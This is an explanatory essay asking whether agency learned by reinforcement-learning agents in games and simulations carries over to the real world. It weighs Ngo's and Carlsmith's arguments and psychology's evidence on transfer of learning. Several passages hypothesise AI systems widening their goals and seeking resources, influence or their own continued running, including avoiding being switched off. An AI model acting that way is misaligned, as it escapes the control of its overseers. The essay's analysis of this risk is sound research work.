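# Does goal-directed skill learned in games, simulations and other narrow training carry over to the real world?

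## What exactly is the worry about agency learned in training?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by rewarding the outcomes of its actions. The system, now usually a neural network, acts in an environment such as a game, a simulator of the physical world, or a software task like repairing a faulty program. A scoring rule turns each result into a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make whatever led to high scores more likely next time. Enough training can produce a chess player that no human can beat. Researchers call the resulting system an agent, meaning only that it acts. Whether it has goals in anything like the way a person does is disputed.

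Much of this training happens in artificial settings, where attempts are easy to repeat and failure harms nobody. What the agent can do elsewhere depends on transfer, the effect of learning in one setting (the training domain) on performance or learning in another (the target domain). Psychologists have argued about transfer in people and animals for over a century. AI safety researchers took up the question because some accounts of AI risk assume a great deal of transfer. On these accounts, a system that learned to pursue goals in games and exercises will go on to pursue goals in the world, and will seek money, influence or its own continued running as means to them. Acts done as a means to a further end are called instrumental behaviour. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, asked in *Technical AGI safety research outside AI* (2019) how agency relates to the ability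 to generalise across very different domains. He listed this among the questions that probably needed expertise from outside his field.

### Ngo's six traits

A year later, Ngo (2020) set out the worry at length in *AGI safety from first principles*, in a chapter titled "Goals and Agency". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs about as well as people across a wide range of tasks.) He separates three ways AI systems might come to hold power over people. They might seek it as a means to other goals, seek it for its own sake, or gain it without aiming to, for instance because people hand it over. Most of the debate concerns power as a means, and it rests on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and gathering resources, help with a very wide range of final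 goals, so agents with quite different final goals should converge on them.

Ngo accepts the thesis but argues that vast resources help only an agent whose final goal is large enough to use them, and that only a certain kind of agent will follow the reasoning to extreme conclusions. He describes that kind of agent by six traits.

| Trait | What the system does | What a lack of it might look like |
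|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | A physics model with a rich picture of the world that leaves out itself and its outputs |
| Planning | Considers many possible courses of action, including long ones | A question-answerer that only ever considers "solve part 1, then part 2" |
| Consequentialism | Chooses among plans by the value of their outcomes | Someone who keeps to a rule whatever comes of it |
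| Scale | Responds to effects that are far away or far in the future | An agent that cares only about small, nearby events |
| Coherence | Works as a whole towards the one plan it judges best | A person torn between impulse and considered aim |
| Flexibility | Adapts its plans as circumstances change | An agent from an environment where one initial plan was usually enough |

Each trait comes in degrees, and a system can be high on one and low on another. A calculator probably has none of them. A satnav has a little consequentialism, since it reroutes drivers around congestion. Joseph Carlsmith, whose report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is a leading statement of the same threat, uses a simpler notion. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* summarises his "agentic planning" as making plans towards objectives, and carrying them out, using models of the world. This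 definition leaves out scale, which is on Ngo's list, so a system that looks only ten minutes ahead could meet it.

His main claim about training is that these traits are abilities a system will develop only if training selects for them, and that intelligence alone does not bring them. He can imagine language models that answer questions no human can answer and still have none of the six traits, much as the human visual system does very useful work without being very goal-directed. He also cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find intellectually hard is often easy for machines and the reverse, as a reason to think that scientific reasoning might be easier to build than desires. But he also sees pressures that favor agency. In a rich simulated world, an agent that plans further ahead will generally do better. Competition with other agents rewards flexible plans, and a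 system that can work out how to do a job by itself is worth more to whoever deploys it. One would therefore expect complex games and simulations to select strongly for agency, or at least for agency inside the game.

### How a small goal could become a large one

Scale is the hard trait to explain, because no training task lasts for decades or spans the planet. A system can acquire goals that large only by generalising from smaller ones. Ngo suggests that an agent might transfer its attitudes towards objects and situations in a simulation to their counterparts in the much larger real world. Alternatively, an agent that always earned its reward by accumulating resources might adopt the goal of amassing as many as possible in any environment. He relies partly on the analogy with human evolution and partly on a thought experiment. A person who stepped out of a simulation into a similar real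 world would presumably still want good food and fulfilling relationships.

The thought experiment is persuasive only to the extent that the simulation resembles the real world. Someone who leaves a faithful simulation will still find food, but an agent that has only ever experienced the strategy game StarCraft will find no mineral fields or opposing army, so it is unclear what in the real world its attitudes would be about.

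Ngo himself calls any description of such generalisation speculative, and he expressed more doubt in replies to readers. Suppose developers reward a system for solving mathematics problems, and during training it can only think. It might learn the goal of solving problems by any means, including seizing more computers, or the goal of solving them by thinking. Every reward it received is consistent with both. Ngo compares this to ordering a coffee. Ordering ten would slightly raise the chance that at least one arrives, but people order one, and only partly to save money. Their goal is to get a coffee rather than to maximise the probability of getting one. He adds that some people treat all their goals this way, so an AI could too.

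In Daniel Filan's interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo described the difficulty more precisely. Developers want a system that abstracts freely about everything, since that is much of what intelligence is, except that it should not abstract from the small goal they gave it to a much larger one. Ngo agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the view that AGI threatens human existence, that this exception gets harder to maintain as intelligence grows. But he did not see why it must already fail in systems only somewhat better than people, which might surpass us at mathematics or research before they surpass us at gathering power.

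Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, restated the argument for the way companies now build large models. They assume a network that is first pretrained to predict very large amounts of text and other data, then trained with RL on a wide range of computer tasks, with human judgements supplying much of the reward. They replace the six traits with a single notion, planning towards internally represented goals. A system does this when it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. A goal is broadly scoped to the extent that it applies over long times, at large scales, across many kinds of task or in unprecedented situations. They take no firm stance on how far existing networks have such goals, but they claim that such goals will become much more common, because planning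 is an efficient way to do long tasks and developers want long tasks done.

They expect the goals to be broad partly because capable networks learn robust concepts, and a goal defined in terms of such concepts will apply as widely as the concepts do. OpenAI trained its model InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French. Another reason is that training tends to favour what is simple, and "follow instructions" may be easier for a network to represent than "follow instructions in English" or "follow instructions up to a particular time step". Developers may also train networks directly on long, open-ended work, such as running a large organisation, in which case the goals would not have to generalise from narrow tasks.

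The French example shows real but modest generalization. InstructGPT had seen plenty of French in pretraining, and a request in French takes no longer to carry out than the same request in English. Generalizing to goals that span years would be a much larger step. The simplicity argument seems stronger, but it depends on what is simple for a network, which nobody can yet predict. Ngo and colleagues also cite Yudkowsky's argument that a rational agent almost certain it has reached its goal will still make ever larger plans to remove the remaining doubt. Readers convinced by the coffee example will still want to know why an agent must think this way.

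The step from broad goals to instrumental behaviour is shorter. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", so even a coffee-fetching robot has a reason to survive. That reason lasts only until the coffee arrives, but a goal that takes decades to achieve would give a system such reasons the whole time, which is why so much of the argument depends on the scope of a system's goals. Training could also reinforce acquiring resources directly, because many tasks require it. The system would then seek resources without reasoning about what they are for.

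### Skill without goals

A sceptic can point to chess. Machines have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, but their superhuman play has not made them superhuman at anything else. A chess engine searches long sequences of moves, compares where they lead and changes course when the opponent plays an unexpected move. It therefore does rather well on half of Ngo's list, but only within chess.

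An agent trained in a game may not have a goal even within the game. Ngo distinguishes an agent's own goals from its design objective, which is what its makers selected it to do well, and uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" for systems that have only a design objective. Insects, for example, maintain complex societies by instinct, with no concept of a society. Ngo thought that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, the agents that DeepMind and OpenAI trained to play the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, probably had only design objectives too. Such systems could still be harmful, as when a program that is very good at trading shares gains power without understanding its effects on society. But the argument that goals transfer from the game to the real world doesn't apply to an agent that has no goals of its own.

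The reply is that a chess engine lacks only a model of the wider world, and that its search method would also work on business or politics if a network could predict well enough how they respond to action. That depends on whether agency is a general ability that needs only a better model of its surroundings, or something a system has to learn again in each domain. Evidence from chess alone can't settle the question, because chess engines have never had such a model.

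### Two ways to train an agent

The worry takes different forms depending on how developers build the agent. On the from-scratch route, a network starts with random settings and learns everything from a game or simulator. Examples include systems related to AlphaStar and the case Ngo treated as central in 2020, an RL agent trained in a complex simulated 3D world. He allowed that long conversations in a language-only setting might work instead. On the pretrained route, developers take a language model already trained on a vast amount of human writing and then apply RL on artificial tasks.

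Current practice resembles the pretrained route. An agent trained from scratch has no concept of money, employers or being switched off unless its game contained them, so it would have to learn from the game both the inclination to pursue goals and the ideas needed to pursue them outside it. A language model has those ideas before RL begins, and it has also learned to imitate people who pursue goals, because such people wrote its training data. RL therefore needs to add much less. This also means that when such a model behaves like an agent in the world, it is hard to tell how much of the behaviour transferred from the artificial tasks and how much was there from pretraining.

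*What goals will AIs have?* works through the pretrained route for an imagined system, "Agent-3", whose training mixes video games, synthetic mathematics and coding problems and computer-use exercises with records of real AI research. Very few of these tasks last a week, yet Agent-3 can work on its own for weeks, because it is capable enough, and its training varied enough, for skill on short tasks to carry over to long ones. Its competence therefore transfers, but the post leaves open which goals it would have and offers six hypotheses. Agent-3 might follow its developers' written rules, what they actually intended, or some distorted version of either. It might pursue high scores for their own sake, or things that went along with high scores in training, such as knowledge, power and resources. The sixth hypothesis covers any other possibility. One reason for caution about all six is that,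 as the post notes, past rewards no longer constrain behaviour far from the training tasks, and what the system does there depends on which goals the training process tended to produce in the first place.

### Four conditions and their product

The worry about transferred agency therefore needs four things to be true of a given system:

- **Competence transfers.** The system can bring about results in the world when it tries to, as it could in training.
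- **Disposition transfers.** It also tends to start, persist in and plan towards goals there, without a person prompting each step.
- **The goal transfers and widens in scope.** What it pursues in the world grows out of what it pursued in training, and now covers larger scales and longer times.
- **Instrumental behaviour in the world follows.** It gathers resources, gains influence or avoids being switched off as a means to that goal.

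A system can have some of these traits without the others. Ngo and colleagues distinguish a system that becomes incompetent in a new setting from one that stays competent but pursues the wrong goal, and they call the second case goal misgeneralisation. A system might also be competent but wait for instructions, or persistently pursue goals that remain small.

The probability that all four hold is a product, in which each factor assumes that the earlier conditions have already held:

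P(all four) = P(competence) × P(disposition, given competence) × P(wider goal, given both) × P(instrumental behaviour, given all three)

No single step is far-fetched, but it is still unlikely that all four hold. With illustrative probabilities, which are not estimates, the chance is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.08, or 8%.

It is easy to leave out the words after "given", and doing so can change the answer a great deal. Someone might estimate how likely instrumental behaviour is in general, rather than how likely it is in a competent, persistent system with a goal of wide scope. In the example, all four conditions hold with probability 0.08. If instrumental behaviour arises in some other way with probability 0.02, its overall probability is 0.10, a quarter of the 0.4 that should go into the product. The table makes the same comparison for the other steps, also with invented figures.

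| Condition | Given all the earlier ones | Taken on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Competence transfers | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Disposition transfers | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| Goal transfers and widens | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Instrumental behaviour follows | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.0084 |

Both columns describe the same imaginary world, but multiplying the figures in the right-hand column understates the risk almost tenfold because the conditions are correlated. A single fact, such as how broadly training generalises, could make all of them likely or all of them unlikely. Some conditions could also be negatively correlated. Ngo suggests that it may be hard to train a widely capable system without giving it common sense, and a system with common sense may be less likely to pursue a small goal to absurd lengths. In that case, competence would make a widened goal less likely, and multiplying the separate figures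 could overstate the risk.

Yudkowsky named the error in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example was Nate Silver's forecast that Donald Trump had to pass six stages to win the 2016 Republican nomination, with a 50% chance at each, or under 2% overall. Once Trump had passed four, the same method implied a 25% chance, while prediction markets put it at 74%. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster assumed. Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, answered that the method is sound when each probability is conditional on the earlier stages being passed, as he said was true of his own staged estimate, which Yudkowsky had criticised. Both are right, so it is important to check whether the probabilities in an estimate are conditional. For example, Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, restates Carlsmith's premises as unconditional claims,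 and notes that Carlsmith made each one conditional on those before it. Probabilities assigned to the restated premises could not simply be multiplied.

Carlsmith acknowledges that multiplying conditional probabilities can understate the risk. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each extra premise tends to lower the total: three steps at 0.9 give 73%, while three at 0.99 give 97%. He also treats estimates from his chain of premises as lower bounds, because a catastrophe could happen without all of them being true. The 8% for the four conditions is a lower bound for the same reason. It leaves out the possibilities that a system seeks resources because training reinforced that behavior, that people hand power to a system that never sought it, and that someone instructs a capable model to pursue a very large goal.

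## What decides whether a skill transfers, and how is transfer measured?

Psychologists have mostly studied the first of the four conditions, whether competence transfers. In the standard experiment, one group practises a first task and then learns a second, while a control group learns only the second. If the trained group reaches a fixed standard on the second task with less practice, the earlier learning has helped. Payne (1982), in *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning*, expresses the saving as a percentage of the practice that the control group needed:

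Percentage transfer = 100 × (C − X) / C

C is the average time (or number of attempts, or errors) that the control group takes to reach the standard, and X is the trained group's average. Suppose student pilots need 10 hours in an aircraft to learn a manoeuvre, and others who have practised it in a simulator need only 5. Transfer is 100 × (10 − 5) / 10 = 50%. If the simulator group had needed 12 hours, the result would be −20%. This is negative transfer, in which earlier learning gets in the way, as when someone driving a hired car tries to indicate and switches on the wipers instead. The maximum is 100%, for a group that needs no further practice, and there is no minimum.

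Transfer percentages from different studies may not mean the same thing. When instructors grade the second task instead of timing it, Payne reverses the subtraction, so an average grade of 10.50 against the control group's 8.75 counts as 20% transfer. The same figure in a timed study would mean 20% less practice time. The formula also leaves out how long the earlier training took. Saving five hours in the aircraft gives the same percentage whether it took five hours in the simulator or five hundred, so the guide also gives a "transfer effectiveness ratio", the hours saved per hour of earlier training.

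### First attempts and later learning

The formula measures how much practice the earlier training saves on the second task, so both groups must be able to practise that task. Many experiments allow only a single attempt. The equivalent for an AI system is zero-shot transfer, its performance in the target domain with no further training there. Transfer can be negative by one of these measures and positive by the other. Suppose an agent trained in a game gets 2% of bookkeeping jobs right at first, while an otherwise identical agent without the game training gets 5%. The game-trained agent then reaches 90% after 600 practice jobs, and the other after 1,000. The game training made first attempts less accurate but reduced the practice needed to reach 90% by 40%.

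Schwartz, Bransford and Sears (2005) report in *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* that studies of people learning a new skill often find negative transfer at first and positive transfer after several attempts. They argue that testing people on a single attempt, with no feedback and nothing to consult, underestimates their ability. In one experiment they describe, Kay Burgess asked ten-year-olds and college students to devise a plan for restoring their state's bald eagle population. Both groups' plans were unworkable, so by the usual measure the college students' extra education had not transferred. But when Burgess asked what they wanted to find out, the children asked what eagles eat and how big they are, while the college students asked which ecosystems support eagles and what had caused the decline.

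Better questions should lead to faster learning, but the experiment measured only the questions. The students were also older and had done well enough at school to reach college, so their schooling may not explain the whole difference. The distinction still matters for AI, because a system that does badly at first in a new setting may learn quickly there, provided it can keep learning after deployment.

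### How far is far?

Near transfer is transfer to a setting similar to the training domain, as when a mechanic repairs a slightly different engine. Far transfer is transfer to a setting that shares little with it, as when a chess player applies a chess principle in business. There is no natural boundary between them. Schmidt and Young (1986), in *Transfer of Movement Control in Motor Skill Learning*, ask whether throwing a ball 20 metres and throwing it 25 metres are two tasks or one. If they are two, someone practising a 30-metre throw is also doing many tasks, since no two throws go exactly the same distance. They conclude that transfer and learning are in the end indistinguishable, because every attempt draws on earlier attempts that differed from it a little.

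*When and where do we apply what we learn* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) describes the distance between training and use along nine dimensions, three for the content of what transfers and six for the context. The table applies them to an invented case, an agent that learned to trade goods against rival players in a computer game and now buys supplies for a real office.

| Dimension | What it asks | The trading agent in the office |
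|---|---|---|
| **Content:** learned skill | Is it a fixed procedure or a general principle? | A memorised series of opening trades is useless, but "compare prices before buying" could help |
| Performance change | Should speed, accuracy or the general approach improve? | It might place orders faster without choosing better suppliers |
| Memory demands | Must the learner recall and select the skill, or only carry it out? | An instruction to compare suppliers does the selecting for it |
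| **Context:** knowledge domain | How similar is the subject matter? | Prices and scarcity remain, while contracts, tax and office politics are new |
| Physical context | Is the place the same? | It has left the game's software for the company's |
| Temporal context | How much time has passed? | Its network does not fade with time, but later training may have altered it |
| Functional context | Is the purpose the same? | Points have become money, and mistakes affect people |
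| Social context | Who else takes part? | Suppliers remember how it treated them, unlike rivals who vanish after each game |
| Modality | Does information come in the same form? | Menus and numbers have given way to emails and invoices |

This agent's training differs greatly from its real-world task on nearly every dimension of context. For a language model trained in a simulated office, with realistic emails and the same purchasing software, the differences would be small on most dimensions, although the change from points to money would be just as great. The question of whether "training in artificial environments" transfers covers both cases. For this reason, Barnett and Ceci reject a single figure for how much far transfer occurs. They find substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions and none for many of the combinations of conditions that matter most.

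The dimensions describe distance, but they do not show which differences destroy a skill and which leave it intact. Psychologists have given several answers to that question.

### Thorndike and Woodworth: identical elements

Around 1900 many educators defended Latin and mathematics on the grounds that they strengthened general powers of attention and reasoning. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested this kind of claim in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. Participants estimated the areas of about 125 paper shapes, with squares of 1, 25 and 100 square centimetres on a card for comparison. They then practised on rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres, checking the true area after every guess, and estimated the original shapes again.

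The paper gives results for six people. By the end of practice, their average errors on the rectangles ranged from 0.4 to 4.0 square centimetres. On triangles, circles and irregular shapes of similar size, their average errors after training still ranged from 5.2 to 21.0 square centimetres. Compared with before training, errors on these shapes fell by four fifths for one person and by less than a third for three, and rose for the other two. Five of the six were more accurate on rectangles of the practised shape than on the other shapes, but without the check after each guess, most were much less accurate even on those rectangles than they had been in practice.

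Thorndike and Woodworth concluded from such results that practice in one activity probably improves another only where the two share identical elements. They thought it misleading to speak of "attention" or "accuracy" as single abilities, because each word covers many separate tendencies to respond to particular things, and improving one may leave the rest unchanged.

Thorndike and Woodworth reported a starker case in a later paper in the series, in which one person spent about 250 minutes marking the verbs in English texts. His time for a set amount of text fell from 617 to 431 seconds, and his errors halved. When he marked other parts of speech, he was only 4% faster than before the training, and his errors rose from 15 to 50. Even the 4% may not be transfer, because people improve at a test just by taking it twice. Eight people who repeated some related tests with no training in between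 became 5% to 14% faster. The area experiment had no comparison group like this, so some of the improvement on new shapes may also have come from repeating the test.

The authors cautioned that they had measured ability after training, not the ability to improve, but later summaries tend to omit this caveat. After training, someone might be no better at a new task at first but still learn it faster. The results are therefore evidence against immediate transfer, but provide little evidence about the saving that Payne's formula measures.

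The theory also doesn't limit what may count as an element. The participant whose errors fell by four fifths had noticed during practice that he tended to guess too low, and he corrected for this on the new shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth treated this habit of correcting as an element common to both tasks. By 1903 Thorndike was including ideas about aims, methods and general principles among the most important elements in education. A theory that broad can explain almost any transfer afterwards, but it can predict transfer only if someone lists the elements first.

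### Judd: a principle that covers both tasks

Charles Judd believed that people transfer what they learn by generalising it. In an experiment he reported in 1908, boys threw darts at a target under twelve inches of water. Light bends as it leaves the water, so the target is not where it appears to be. Some of the boys had learned the theory of refraction, but at first this did not help them, because everyone had to learn to throw the dart. When the experimenters reduced the depth to four inches, the boys without the theory kept making large errors, while those who knew it adjusted quickly, apparently because they understood why their old aim no longer worked.

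Judd published neither the scores nor the number of boys. In 1941 Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder repeated the experiment with 90 eighth-grade boys, using an air gun because darts tended to bounce off the water. The boys shot first at a target six inches deep and then at one two inches deep. A control group of 30 received no explanation. Group A read a short account of refraction, and group B read the same account plus a sentence stating that the displacement grows with depth. The table shows the average number of shots each group needed to master the target.

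| Group | Six inches | Two inches |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 9.10 | 6.03 |
| A: refraction explained | 8.50 | 5.37 |
| B: refraction explained, with the effect of depth | 7.73 | 4.63 |

By the percentage formula, group B, with its explanation, needed 15% fewer shots than the control group at six inches and 23% fewer at two. All the differences are in the same direction, but with 30 boys in a group, only the one between group B and the control group at two inches is much larger than chance would readily produce. The result supports a weaker version of Judd's account. Unlike in his account, the theory helped from the start, and the boys without it coped well with the change of depth.

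Hendrickson and Schroeder took the drop of about three shots between the two depths, which was nearly the same in every group, as transfer from the first problem to the second. Their design cannot show this because no group began at two inches. The second problem may have been easier, since the target appeared only about one inch out of place instead of three. Judd's experiment has the same gap. No boys started at four inches, so it is unclear whether practice at twelve inches harmed the untaught group or only failed to help.

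### Gick and Holyoak: knowing without noticing

Both groups of taught boys knew that refraction was relevant to the target, because the experimenters had explained it for that purpose. Outside the laboratory, usually nobody points out which earlier learning applies. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) separated the ability to use a solution from the tendency to think of it unprompted.

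One study used a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that rays can destroy, but rays that strong also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays do nothing. One solution is to send several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only 8% of students thought of this unaided. Others first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road will explode under a large force, so he sends small groups down many roads to arrive together. Of the students who read this story and were told it might contain a hint, 76% found the ray solution.

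The hint mattered a great deal. In a further experiment, students memorised the general's story and two irrelevant ones, then attempted the ray problem. With a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 out of 12 solved it. Without the hint, 3 out of 15 did, and perhaps only one of those three had seen the connection. Both groups remembered the story equally well, so most of the students without the hint failed to use a story they knew.

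Comparing two stories with the same solution helped people transfer it to a new problem in *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983). Adding a statement of the principle to a single story helped little. The benefit of comparison was fragile, though. In *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer* (Catrambone and Holyoak, 1989), 47% of students who had compared two stories then solved the ray problem without a hint. When they first spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire, 11% solved it, about the rate expected from people who had read no story.

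| What came before the ray problem | Solved without a hint | Solved in total, once given a hint |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 8% | – |
| One story, memorised alone | 41% | 76% |
| One story, memorised with two irrelevant ones | 20% | 92% (a separate group) |
| Two stories compared, problem given at once | 47% | 68% |
| Two stories compared, then 30 minutes on another task | 11% | 71% |
| Two stories compared, problem given a week later | 7% | 47% |

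The groups had only 12 to 50 people and all the rows concern one puzzle, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the gap between the two columns is too large and consistent to dismiss. A half-hour delay and a change of activity eliminated nearly all the unprompted solutions but barely changed the number of prompted ones. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, describes the same problem in classrooms, where students have often learned the material but do not realise that it applies.

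Better training can help people notice that a solution they learned earlier applies to a new problem. Catrambone and Holyoak gave people three stories, asked detailed questions about what the solutions had in common, and slightly reworded the ray problem to bring out the shared feature. This raised the rate of unprompted solutions even after a week and a change of setting, but all three were needed. They also cite earlier work in which people made the connection unaided several days later, when the story and the problem shared an obvious surface feature.

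### Singley and Anderson: counting the shared rules

The theory of identical elements lacked a list of elements written down in advance until Mark Singley and John Anderson supplied one. In *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill* (1989), they described a skill as a set of production rules. Each rule pairs a condition with an action, such as pressing a certain key when the goal is to delete a word and the cursor is at its start. To predict transfer, a researcher writes out the rules for both tasks and counts how many of the second task's rules the learner already has.

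If the second task needs 100 rules, the first has taught 60 of them, and every rule takes equally long to learn, the trained learner has 40 left to learn. The control group has all 100 to learn, so the predicted transfer is 100 × (100 − 40) / 100 = 60%. Singley and Anderson tested such predictions on text-editing programs. People who had learned one line-by-line editor learned another much faster, but they gained less when they moved to a full-screen editor, which shared fewer rules with the first.

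Two text editors with no commands in common may still share rules, because a rule can be more abstract than a keystroke. For example, "If a change is too big to make at once, split it into parts" applies in any editor. The theory also explains how negative transfer can fade. An old rule may produce the wrong action in the new program, but there are usually few such rules and the learner soon corrects them, while the shared rules continue to save effort. This fits the pattern Schwartz and colleagues report, in which a poor start is followed by faster progress.

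The drawback is that someone must be able to write out the rules. This is feasible for using a text editor but much harder for running a department. A trained neural network also doesn't come with a list of the rules it follows.

### An agent that leaves its game

Suppose the trading agent learned in its game to buy up scarce goods before its rivals could. Whether it would do the same with office supplies depends on which of these accounts is right.

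Thorndike and Woodworth would expect little transfer, because on their view the agent has learned responses to particular prices, goods and opponents, and these will carry over only as far as the office presents the same things. They would also doubt that it had learned to plan in general, since on their view "planning", like "attention", is one word for many separate abilities. Judd would ask whether the agent had grasped why buying early works. If it had, it would buy early when supplies were short but not when they were plentiful, even in an unfamiliar market. But a teacher told Judd's boys the principle, whereas reinforcement learning supplies only a score. Training in many games with different degrees of scarcity might help an agent learn the principle, because no fixed habit would do well in all of them.

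According to Singley and Anderson, whether a skill transfers depends on the condition of the learned rule, the "if" part that determines when it applies. The rule "If the price of ore is rising, buy ore" will never apply in an office that buys no ore. The rule "If something I need is becoming scarce, secure a supply" could apply almost anywhere, and would be a small piece of instrumental behaviour. In a game where ore is the only scarce good, we can't tell from the agent's score which rule it has learned.

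Gick and Holyoak's results suggest that the agent might have the useful rule but not apply it until someone pointed out the resemblance. Under the four conditions, that would be competence without disposition. Giving hints therefore changes what a test measures, from what a system tends to do to what it can do, and the scores could be as far apart as 20% without hints and 92% with them.

Some of the disagreement between these theories is about wording. Once Thorndike had accepted general principles as elements, he and Judd could describe the same experiment in either vocabulary. The remaining question is an empirical one about how abstract the learning from a given kind of training is. Judd's learners faced a different problem from Gick and Holyoak's, so the two sets of findings on whether stating a principle helps do not necessarily conflict. Judd's boys already knew where to apply refraction,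 whereas Gick and Holyoak's students had to realise for themselves that a military story was relevant to a medical problem.

The conflict between Gick and Holyoak's findings and the theory of production rules is more fundamental, because a production rule takes effect whenever its condition is met, even if nobody notices an analogy. Gick and Holyoak's students had read a story once or twice and practised nothing, so they may never have formed such a rule. An agent that has played millions of games has had many chances to form one, and might apply it unprompted far more readily than the students applied what they had read. But Thorndike and Woodworth's participants made one to two thousand estimates and still judged rectangles better than triangles, so long practice on narrow material may produce only rules with narrow conditions.

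The transfer of abstract rules is also hard to measure. The most widely useful rules, such as splitting a goal into parts or trying another method when the first fails, are the ones a language model is most likely to have learned in pretraining. If so, the proper control, which is the same model without the game training, will have them too. Both versions would then learn the new job equally fast, and the formula would give transfer close to zero even though the skill works nearly everywhere.

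## Does practising one demanding activity make people more capable in general?

Around 1900, educators defended Latin as training for the mind in general. Companies now sell brain-training programs on similar grounds, and some schools teach chess in the hope of improving pupils' mathematics. For two decades psychologists have tested whether activities like these raise general mental ability. The theory of identical elements predicts that they will improve little beyond the activity itself. If the theory is wrong about people, that would be some reason to think a demanding game could also make an AI agent more capable at other tasks.

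### The missing control group

Much of the research is about working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time and work with it. People with more of it tend to reason better and do better at school and at work, so training it looks like an efficient way to improve performance in many other areas.

In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that young adults who practised the "dual n-back" task gained more than a control group on a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In this task, a square moves around a screen while a voice reads out letters, and the player must say whether the current position or letter matches the one n steps earlier. The program raised n as the player improved. People who trained for more days gained more on the intelligence test.

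But the control group had done nothing but take the test twice. People who have spent weeks on exercises meant to sharpen the mind may try harder on the second test, and the control group had no such reason to. An active control group addresses this problem by spending the same time on another demanding task. In 2013 Thomas Redick and colleagues gave two groups 20 sessions each, one of dual n-back and the other of a visual search task that also got harder as people improved, while a third group did nothing. Both trained groups got better at what they practised, but the n-back training produced no gain on any of the tests of fluid intelligence or other abilities.

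In Redick's experiment, the n-back group did no better than even the people who had not trained at all, so the experiment doesn't show whether Jaeggi's result came from a placebo effect or from chance. Distinguishing the two takes many studies.

### Pooling the studies

Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined 14 meta-analyses covering 21,968 participants. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Theirs was a "second-order" meta-analysis, which averages the results of other meta-analyses. They expressed each result as g, which is how much more the trained group improved than the control group, in standard deviations. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, a g of 0.30 would be 4.5 points.

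The first of three models (k = 99 samples) covers near transfer, from working-memory training to other memory tasks. The second (k = 119) covers far transfer from the same training to abilities such as reasoning, language and processing speed. The third (k = 233) adds the far-transfer effects of video games, music lessons, chess lessons and exergames, which combine mental and physical exercise.

| Training and outcome | All studies | Active controls only | Active controls, corrected for publication bias |
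|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory, near transfer | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Working memory, far transfer | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| All programmes, far transfer | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Music (children) | 0.19 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Chess (children) | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Action video games (adults) | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Other video games (adults) | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Positive results tend to be published more often than null ones, and correcting for this publication bias involved some judgement. Where the main test gave no evidence of a real effect, Sala and colleagues generally chose the corrected estimate closest to zero, so a final estimate of zero is weaker evidence than it seems. For action video games, their two preferred methods gave implausible negative values (−0.43 and −0.11), so they used a third. But the overall conclusion hardly depends on the correction, because limiting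 the analysis to studies with active controls had already reduced far transfer to 0.04. Pooling those studies directly gave an average of 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.07, the top of which is equivalent to about one IQ point.

Near transfer remained after both adjustments, and it was about twice as large in children without learning disabilities as in adults. But trainees may have learned techniques that help on memory tests without increasing their working memory capacity. Sala and colleagues favour this explanation because a real increase in capacity should have improved reasoning as well.

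The figures for individual activities are not equally reliable. The one for chess rests on three studies with active controls, and Gobet and Sala accept in a later review, *Cognitive training*, that there are too few such studies. Of the field as a whole, they write, "Far-transfer effects do not exist." They think that researchers who call the evidence mixed are mistaking noise for disagreement, and they illustrate this with an example from a statistics textbook. In the example, a computer generated the results of 30 studies of job satisfaction and commitment to one's employer. The true correlation was 0.33 in all of them, but the samples were small, so the observed correlations ran from −0.10 to 0.56 and only 19 were significant. Significant results were more common in large organisations, which might suggest a theory about organisation size, but the labels had been assigned at random.

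Training studies are small too. The median is about 20 people per group, but reliably detecting an effect of 0.30 takes about 175, so it is unsurprising that new trials still have mixed results. In *Executive Function and Transfer Effect Training in Children*, a 2025 pilot, training improved neither task switching nor fluid intelligence. In *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training for enhancing*, a 2026 trial with older people, participants who trained several mental skills got better at remembering to do things at the right time, and their improvement was broader than that of people who trained only working memory.

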